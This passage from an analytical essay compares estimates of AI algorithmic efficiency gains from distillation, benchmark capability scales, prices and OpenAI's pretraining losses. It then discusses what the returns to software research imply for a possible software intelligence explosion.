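This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that datasets ranked in nearly the same order at every scale they tested. But Li and colleagues gave larger models a larger pool of text to filter, so good text never ran short, while Mohri and colleagues kept the pool fixed as they increased compute. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, close to a full archive of the public web up to 2022, they predict that training on raw text could start to work better than training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. Below that level, filtering would still save compute, though perhaps less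 than small experiments suggest.

#### Compute that nobody counts

Distillation can make a small model look extremely efficient. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which learned from the outputs of BERT, an earlier Google language model. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. By the usual method, which counts only DistilBERT's own training compute, this is an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold.

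This leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. If training BERT took 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT took 3, the developers needed 103 units to produce the small model from scratch, so they saved nothing. If ten small models shared BERT as their teacher, each would require 13 units, including its share of BERT's training, and the gain would be about eightfold. The same problem arises when a large model generates training text for a smaller one.

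Distillation saves compute for a developer who already has the large model, but as Ho points out, it doesn't make the largest training runs more productive. A developer whose biggest model took 10^25 FLOP can use it to produce a similarly capable model with less compute, but cannot expect to reach a higher level by spending another 10^25 FLOP on distillation. Multiplying the training compute of frontier models by the gain from distillation would therefore overstate their effective compute.

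Distillation can't explain much of Epoch's eight-month estimate, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. It matters more for estimates based on recent models, whose developers rarely disclose how much of the training data came from other models.

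## Estimates from benchmark scores, prices and recent loss figures

Perplexity on Wikipedia text was a good measure of progress while developers improved their models mainly through pretraining. It became much less useful after 2023 because leading developers had stopped reporting it for new models and more of the improvement came from later stages of training. One such stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all.

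The omission is large. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that teaching models to reason at length before answering had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. Their estimate excludes the extra computation that a reasoning model uses on every answer. If pretraining compute requirements halve every eight months, a tenfold gain in pretraining takes more than two years.

Researchers have therefore turned to test scores, to prices and, since November 2026, to losses that OpenAI measured on its own code.

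### A common scale for benchmarks

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of ability to track progress for long. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. On an easy test, two strong models may both get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale:

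score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the logistic function from the ImageNet regression. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α_b of 2, GPT-4 (estimated capability 1.60) should score about 31% and GPT-5 (2.65) about 79%. Not every model has to take every test. If several models took both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is, and the hard test can then rank models that are too good for the easy one.

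The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its α_b to 1.

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula doesn't include dates or compute, so the steady rise is a finding rather than an assumption. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

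#### From capability to compute

To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers related capability to training compute F:

C_m = k × log₁₀(F_m) + b_m

Here k is the capability gained from a tenfold increase in compute, and b_m is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from models that share a training recipe, then used k to calculate b for the other models. They divided the yearly rise in b by k to express it in orders of magnitude of compute.

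By this method, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which rests on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama family. A rough calculation shows why k matters so much. Suppose frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year while frontier training compute grows fourfold:

| Capability gained from tenfold compute (k) | Yearly rise in b | Implied gain from algorithms in one year |
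|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 40× |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 17× |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 5.9× |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 2.1× |

A low k reduces the estimated contribution of compute relative to algorithms in two ways. Less of the observed improvement is attributed to bigger training runs, and the remainder is equivalent to more compute. The small exponents in the WikiText regression had the same effect.

Other calculations with the same scale gave higher or more scattered results. An ordinary least-squares regression put progress at about twentyfold a year. The researchers also looked directly at how much less compute later models used to reach the same capability. Those results ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

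The main analysis excluded models known to be distilled, though it probably still included some whose distillation was undisclosed. Including the known distilled models made little difference to the result.

A single capability score also hides specialisation. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If developers increasingly train for the skills that popular benchmarks measure, b will rise faster than the general quality of their methods.

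### The least compute that reaches a given score

An online analysis from December 2025 used a more direct method, without a scaling law or an estimate of k. It combined Epoch AI's training compute figures with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several target scores, it listed the models that reached the target with less compute than any earlier model had needed, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

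The models came out between 2023 and 2025. Across the target scores, the required compute fell each year by a median factor of 16 and a weighted average factor of 57, which the analysis rounds to 60. At these rates, the required compute halves about every three months and two months respectively, compared with every eight months for pretraining.

The results vary widely by target score. The compute required fell 8.6-fold a year for a score of 20, 210-fold for a score of 25 and about 30,000-fold for a score of 45, but only about twofold for a score of 50. Some of these trend lines are based on very little data, and the one for a score of 50 connects two models released about a month apart. When the analysis included models with less certain compute figures, the estimated fall for one target score was more than 10^16-fold a year.

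A critic argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the results. Both had used a lot of compute for the performance they achieved, so any later model that matched them would look remarkably efficient. When the analyst reran the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim.

Even in the rerun, the method is sensitive to compute figures that are too low by mistake. It picks the model with the least recorded compute at each date, so such a figure can become the new record and steepen the line, while a figure that is too high usually has no effect. In an early version of the analysis, a few wrong entries produced rates of around 200-fold. Using only the most reliable compute figures gave a median of 13-fold and a weighted average of 47-fold, so these errors probably don't account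 for most of the result.

Other biases are harder to check. Developers of later models had more opportunity to train for these benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. Many recent models also reason at length, which improves their scores but requires more computation per answer.

Two Alibaba models show how computation can shift from training to use. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much, and scored higher. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices the analyst considered most realistic, the newer model cost around $38 to test and the older one $3.40, so a user who needs many answers might still prefer the older model.

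Despite their disagreement, the analyst and the critic expected similar progress over the following year. Both forecast how little compute a model would need in September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The analyst's forecast implied a 20-fold fall in compute, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and the critic's implied a 13-fold fall. The critic added that such a comparison would still overstate the underlying progress.

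#### Catching up and moving the frontier

Such comparisons measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls after someone first achieves it. They do not measure how much algorithmic progress improves the most capable models when compute is held fixed, which can happen at a different rate.

A developer that is catching up can use distillation and copy methods that the leading company has published, and it already knows that the goal is achievable. None of these advantages helps a company trying to build the first model with a new capability.

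Frontier progress could in principle be faster than catch-up by the same measure if extra compute brings steeply diminishing returns, as it does for the highest ImageNet targets. It is unclear how steeply returns diminish for test scores.

A 16-fold yearly fall can therefore be used to estimate how soon smaller developers can reproduce today's leading models, but not how fast effective compute grows at the frontier.

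### Falling prices

Researchers can also use prices in place of the missing compute figures, since companies publish their prices even when they keep everything else secret. But prices reflect the cost of running a model, not training it.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. The prices came from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to October 2025. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

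Counting the whole cost of a test matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

For each benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the cost on the score and the date. They included only models on the price-performance frontier, those for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better. The cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. When they included all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

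That fall reflects better algorithms, cheaper hardware and stronger competition between sellers. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divided the remaining trend by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year.

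The adjustment is sensible but imperfect, because competition among sellers of open-weight models could also have increased during the period, and any resulting fall in profit margins would be counted as algorithmic progress. The trend also depends heavily on performance. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. The SWE-bench data are too sparse to rule out zero progress.

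Threefold a year is almost the same as the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but the two figures measure different savings, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Under the corrected scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would need about 2.6 times as much training text to reach the same loss, so its training compute would be 1.3 times as high. Each token would take half as much computation to produce. A study of prices would therefore record a twofold gain, while a study of training compute would record a drop in efficiency.

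#### Epoch's 2026 price report

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a larger study of prices that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The study tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% each quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold fall in a year.

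One of its examples is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which an OpenAI reasoning model could reach for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach it for about 0.04 cents a question, some 725 times less.

| Category | Fall per quarter | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47% | 13× |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10× |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19× |
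| Just after a model first reaches the score | 66% | 75× |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

The slowdown in the last two rows suggests that much of the early fall has little to do with algorithms. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can charge a premium until competitors arrive. The 13-fold figure includes this effect, along with cheaper chips, better ways of running models and any selling at a loss by AI companies. It measures what customers pay, so it is only a loose upper guide to how much less computation a given answer requires.

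Whether prices are still falling depends on how they are measured. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that, adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens.

The gap between twofold and 13-fold probably comes largely from the choice of models. Epoch's study tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that a cost-conscious buyer would avoid. Gundlach and colleagues had found a similar but smaller difference between frontier models and all models.

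The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimated rate of progress. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, or a factor of about 1.6. A set of benchmarks can be good enough for ranking models and still give a misleading rate of progress.

### OpenAI's loss figures

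In November 2026, loss on a fixed text became available again for some leading models, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He also proposed that AI companies use perplexity in shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, before any reinforcement learning, and the test text comes from parts of OpenAI's own codebase that the models did not train on.

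According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. These losses are for program code, which is more predictable than prose, so they are not comparable with losses on Wikipedia text.

Most of the fall is recent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted the losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines with a break between them. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

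With only 13 models, the exact ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It is clearer that there is a break than how large it is. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that the large improvement begins with GPT-5.3.

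#### What the losses can't show without compute

A faster fall in loss could come from better methods, larger training runs or both. The losses were published without figures for training compute, so they can't be used to separate these causes. They also don't show how much extra compute it would take to lower the loss on this text by a given amount.

That second gap alone makes a large difference. The table converts METR's two rates into growth in effective compute under two invented assumptions about the effect of a tenfold increase.

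| Fall in loss from tenfold effective compute | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.7× | 36× |
| 0.05 | 2.8× | 1,300× |

Even if the first row were right, the 36-fold growth could come from a 12-fold increase in physical compute and a 3-fold gain from algorithms, or from a 4-fold increase in compute and a 9-fold gain from algorithms. A loss that falls seven times as fast therefore does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast.

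The earlier period also looks odd. In both rows, effective compute grew no faster than an eight-month halving time would produce with no increase in physical compute. Unless these assumptions are far off, OpenAI's pretraining progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025.

This fits an explanation from the forum user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the research it had accumulated and the computing capacity that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

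If that is what happened, the break reflects the timing of releases more than the pace of research. Timing has less effect on the average over the whole period. From GPT-3.5 to the best models of late 2026, the loss fell by at least 0.19 in about four years, or about 0.05 a year. That is twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one. gw's account is a reconstruction from public remarks, and only OpenAI's compute records could confirm it.

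Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the loss figures may not account for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI describes the test set as small. The test set consists entirely of code, so if newer models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on the test set would fall faster than their loss on other text.

#### Losses and test scores disagree

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, partly supports a general acceleration. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, which again suggests that OpenAI was making up for earlier slow progress. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

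METR researchers noted on 5 December that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up when OpenAI's loss began improving faster. According to Techkoll, they hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as the steps of a long chain of reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss stays flat, and the balance between gains in that skill and gains in loss may have changed over time.

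The earlier history is consistent with this. Epoch AI finds that a previous acceleration in the ECI roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the progress that loss does not capture. Among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models have the same perplexity, the ECI still rises 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). The result was similar for perplexity on code and on web text. This suggests that about half of recent progress in open-weight models does not show up in perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading closed models.

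### What each number measures

Ho's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, which corresponds to a halving time of between two months and a year. This judgement is based on many of the studies described here, so it is not independent evidence.

The estimates differ partly because of error and partly because they measure different quantities. An estimate of a threefold fall in the cost of running a model and an estimate of a 16-fold fall in the compute needed to train one can both be correct.

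| Estimate | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText regression (2024) | Pretraining compute for a given perplexity | About 2.8× a year | Leaves out later training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability | About 6× a year (2 to 50) | Effect of compute estimated from 12 models |
| Least compute for a given score (2025) | How fast later developers catch up | 16× to 60× a year | Sensitive to single models; includes help from stronger models |
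| Ho and Berg (2025) | Training compute saved by reasoning | About 10×, once | Ignores the extra computation per answer |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model at a given score, without hardware and competition effects | About 3× a year | Adjustments are approximate |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price for a given score, all causes together | 13× a year | Includes cheaper chips and changing profit margins |
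| Zhu | Quality-adjusted price across the market | About 2× a year | Depends on the choice of benchmarks |
| Cotra and Denain | Change in the rate at which OpenAI's pretraining loss falls | About 7× faster since early 2026 | No compute figures, so no efficiency rate |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | Efficiency over all stages of training | 10× a year (2 to 50) | A judgement, not a measurement |

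## What the estimates mean for AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until machines far surpassed people. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats this "intelligence explosion" as a question about investment and asks what return a mind gets from using its abilities to improve itself, for example by designing faster computers or better algorithms for thinking. If the return is high, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but if it is low, improvements take longer and longer to find.

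Yudkowsky expected a high return, based on evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. Nobody had yet measured how fast neural networks were becoming more efficient. The two Epoch studies later did, but calculating the return also requires knowing how much research effort produced those gains. Neither study includes data on how many researchers were involved or how hard they worked.

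The estimates don't include how many researchers it took to produce the progress, which matters a great deal. Suppose the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If a constant number of researchers achieved this, a growing workforce of AI systems doing research could make progress much faster. But if the number of researchers also had to double every eight months, ideas were getting harder to find so quickly that a growing AI workforce would only just maintain the pace.

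### How the rates entered forecasts

Early forecasts used the rate of algorithmic progress without accounting for the resources needed to produce it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system and when a developer could afford it. Faster algorithmic progress makes that date earlier. Cotra's median was around 2050. Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's view that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra assumed slower progress than later evidence suggests.

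Researchers may improve fastest on the tasks they measure, so benchmark results can overstate general progress. Cotra lowered the assumed rate of progress to allow for this, and Tom Davidson made a similar argument in a 2023 model of how quickly AI might advance. The model covered everything that increases effective compute, including chip research, growing spending on compute and better software. It also included the effects of automating only part of the research, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

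Later work concentrates on a narrower case, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and software improves faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed. It could happen sooner than an explosion that needs new factories, and governments would find it harder to control by regulating chips. Whether it could happen at all depends largely on one number.

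### The returns to software research

That number, r, comes from a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI software, it is:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of a compute slowdown has the same form. Here E is all research effort, not only compute for experiments, and θ is a constant. As before, A is efficiency, λ sets how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how much harder further improvements become. λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The returns to software research are the ratio of the two exponents:

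r = λ/β

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the model gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. If r is 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate.

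Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| | Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r |
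|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

Improvements get harder to find in both rows. In the first row, the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, while the workforce only doubles. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed. The values of r follow from a simpler definition of the same quantity, in which doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. In the first row, cumulative effort must eventually triple for each doubling of efficiency, so r is log 2/log 3.

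Taken literally, the second row implies infinite efficiency after eight months. Real software must have some limit, so in a later paper Forethought lowers r a little with every doubling until r reaches zero. Forethought guesses that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first systems that can fully automate AI research.

Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in ten months. Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down from its starting pace, and automation could make that pace very fast.

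#### From a yearly rate to r

If efficiency and cumulative research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio of the two rates on a logarithmic scale:

r = log(yearly growth of efficiency) / log(yearly growth of effort)

The table applies this to Epoch's estimate of a roughly threefold gain a year for language models and to Ho's guess of a tenfold gain for all stages of training. The growth rates for effort are invented.

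| Yearly growth of cumulative effort | r if efficiency grows 3× a year | r if efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 2× | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 4× | 0.8 | 1.7 |

In every row, moving from 3× to 10× multiplies r by 2.1, which is less than the "several-fold" increase Ho writes that this correction should produce. Even a forecaster who knew the exact gain in efficiency could still estimate r as above or below 1, depending on how fast research effort had grown.

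The uncertainty in the doubling time is also enough to put r either above or below 1. If effort doubles every 12 months, r is 12 divided by the doubling time of efficiency in months. A doubling time of 8 months gives an r of 1.5, and the original interval of 5 to 14 months gives a range from 2.4 down to 0.86.

### Estimates of r

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho combined rates of progress with measures of research effort. For image classification, they used Epoch's nine-month doubling time and counted authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. They made similar estimates for several other kinds of software.

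| Field | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90% interval) |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90% interval) |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90% interval) |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.15 (standard error) |

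Only the SAT interval lies entirely above 1, and it relies on the least direct estimate of the rate of progress. Erdil and his co-authors assumed that SAT software had doubled in efficiency every two years, like Moore's law, because the time-leap study had found that twenty years of better software helped at least as much as twenty years of better hardware.

Each of the first four estimates is based on a single average rate of progress, which can't determine both λ and β. The researchers therefore began with very broad prior distributions, under which r could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.03 to 37, and updated them with that rate. This narrowed the range a great deal, but one observation isn't enough to test whether the model fits.

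The interval for computer vision also leaves out a large source of uncertainty, because the calculation treats the nine-month doubling time as exact. Dividing the growth rates directly gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. With the same growth in authors, r would be 3.3 if the doubling time were 4 months and 0.5 if it were 25 months, the two ends of Epoch's interval.

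#### The chess estimate

The data on Stockfish are much better. Volunteers' computers log every test of a proposed change, and the developers record how much each version improves, which gave Erdil and his co-authors 255 measurements of progress. This was enough data to fit the whole model instead of dividing one growth rate by another.

Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing grew 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The simple ratio is accurate only when both quantities have grown steadily for long enough to settle into a stable relationship. Stockfish's testing rose and fell, and its efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network. The values in the table of invented growth rates come from the same division, so they could also be far off if AI research has not grown steadily.

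*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of the work, puts more weight on chess than on the other fields because of its data. The chess result is slightly below the threshold but consistent with a value above it. However, chess is also the field that least resembles AI research, since improving Stockfish does not require training a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

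#### Who counts as a researcher?

Counting authors is also difficult because useful ideas cross between fields. Language models use residual connections, which pass signals around layers of a network and came largely from computer vision research. Counting only language researchers misses that contribution, but counting all AI researchers includes many whose work had no effect on language models. The narrower count usually grows faster because a new field starts small, and faster growth in effort means a lower r.

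Even a well-measured input may explain little. When Erdil and his colleagues fitted the model to US productivity from 1948 to 2014, they could not establish that the number of researchers had any effect. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so closely that the 67 years of data contained about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations.

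In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill tried two measures of research input for language models. When they used the number of published papers, the whole 90% interval for r was above 1. Their other measure combined OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, with its spending on compute, which grew about 3.7-fold a year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, and efficiency is assumed to have grown threefold a year, their formula gives an r of about 0.96.

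On fixed hardware, r would be smaller still, because automation multiplies the researchers but not the compute for their experiments. Under Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, this cuts every estimate of r to a third. The OpenAI estimate falls to 0.32, and even with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency it would be only 0.67. The size of the cut depends on how easily clever researchers can substitute for experiments, and there is little real-world data on that.

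#### Forethought's estimates

Eth and Davidson get higher values of r from the estimate for computer vision and from a rough calculation for algorithms in general. In the rough calculation, the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise particular caution about this result.

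They then raise their estimate of r to account for two things that studies of training efficiency leave out. Improvements made after pretraining multiply the gains from better pretraining, and some software improvements give AI systems new abilities rather than reducing the compute needed for existing ones. Each could raise r by up to a factor of two. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4 under recent conditions and about 0.5 to 2 with hardware held constant.

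Forethought's later paper, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. This gives a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate once AI systems had taken over the research. Their simulations also include the initial jump in speed from automation. Software alone produces more than three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year in about 60% of the simulations, and more than ten years' worth in about 20%.

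These ranges depend heavily on judgement. The two upward adjustments and the reduction for fixed hardware are guesses. The model also depends on how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, while the Epoch studies measured how much compute it takes to train an AI model. Eth and Davidson expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at similar rates, but a developer can improve one by making the other worse.

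Tadepalli uses a different model, in which AI research consists of many tasks and AI systems take over more of them as they become more capable. An explosion requires AI systems to become capable of new tasks quickly enough, and to become more efficient quickly enough at the tasks they already do. Recent progress seems fast enough to meet the first condition and borderline for the second. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor.

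With so many estimates close to the threshold, even a moderate bias in the measured rate could change the conclusion.

### Does scale dependence weaken the case?

Researchers measured all these rates of progress while training runs were growing. Ho argues that this makes estimates of r too high. Much of the measured gain may come from a few methods, above all the transformer, whose advantage over older methods increases with scale. The usual models attribute the whole gain to research effort, sometimes together with compute for experiments. If larger training runs produced part of the gain, that part would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

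According to Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, holding compute fixed in the reconstruction from small training experiments lengthened the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. If research effort doubled every year, this would lower r from 1.7 to 0.92, which changes the prediction from accelerating progress to progress that fizzles out.

Ho also thinks the usual threefold rate is too low, and correcting it would raise r. Raising the yearly gain from 3× to 10× multiplies r by 2.1, while holding compute fixed roughly halves it, so the two corrections nearly cancel. That result deserves little confidence, because the halving comes from very small models and excludes training after pretraining.

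Ho concludes that an explosion now seems less likely than before, though still possible. AI systems doing research might find methods that bring large gains without larger training runs, or a great many small improvements that work at any scale. Ho suspects that both would be hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found such improvements already. Better data, such as better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, could be another route if gains from data depend less on scale, but Ho does not know how large those gains could be. He still puts the probability of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at around 15%.

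Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If training at each larger scale makes new improvements possible, AI systems that took over research after compute had grown rapidly might find many that nobody had looked for yet. Forethought's notes mention this possibility but don't estimate how large the effect would be.

#### Davidson's reply

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence inflates r but argues that the amount depends on how a company measures its progress. Davidson invented all the numbers in the argument for illustration.

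Davidson first gives a hypothetical example in which the error is large. A mixture-of-experts design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it. Training runs then grow a thousandfold, and at the new scale it makes training 4 times as efficient. An analyst who credits the researchers with the fourfold gain will greatly overestimate how much the discovery would have helped on fixed hardware.

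But a company probably compares its newest methods with its previous ones, not with those from many years ago. For example, it might train its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It would then use the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to calculate how much compute those methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from such calculations.

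In this comparison, the new methods still benefit from a larger training run. The company can remove that benefit by training a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the compute of 2025, then working out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that model. The last row below assumes that research effort doubles each year.

| | Usual comparison | Comparison at the 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
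| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute needed with the 2025 methods | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gain from new methods | 3.3× | 2.5× |
| Implied r | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The overstatement is much smaller than in the mixture-of-experts example because compute has grown only threefold between the two models. It is even smaller if the company measures its progress every few months, which Davidson thinks is likely.

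The errors from four quarterly measurements add up to less than the error from one annual measurement. Suppose the improvements in the table arrive evenly over the year, and each saves more compute at larger scales. With annual measurement, all of the year's improvements benefit from the whole year's growth in compute, whereas with quarterly measurement, each quarter's improvements benefit from only one quarter's growth. On these assumptions, annual measurement overstates r by about 31% and quarterly measurement by about 7%.

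#### Where the two arguments meet

Davidson's argument is sound for a company that measures its progress in this way, but the published estimates of r don't. The estimate for computer vision uses a rate that Epoch fitted to ten years of models, and the estimates for language models use similar long-run rates. Ho's objection therefore still applies to most of the existing evidence. Davidson's reply shows that better evidence could largely avoid the problem, and that the high rates rumoured inside companies may already avoid it.

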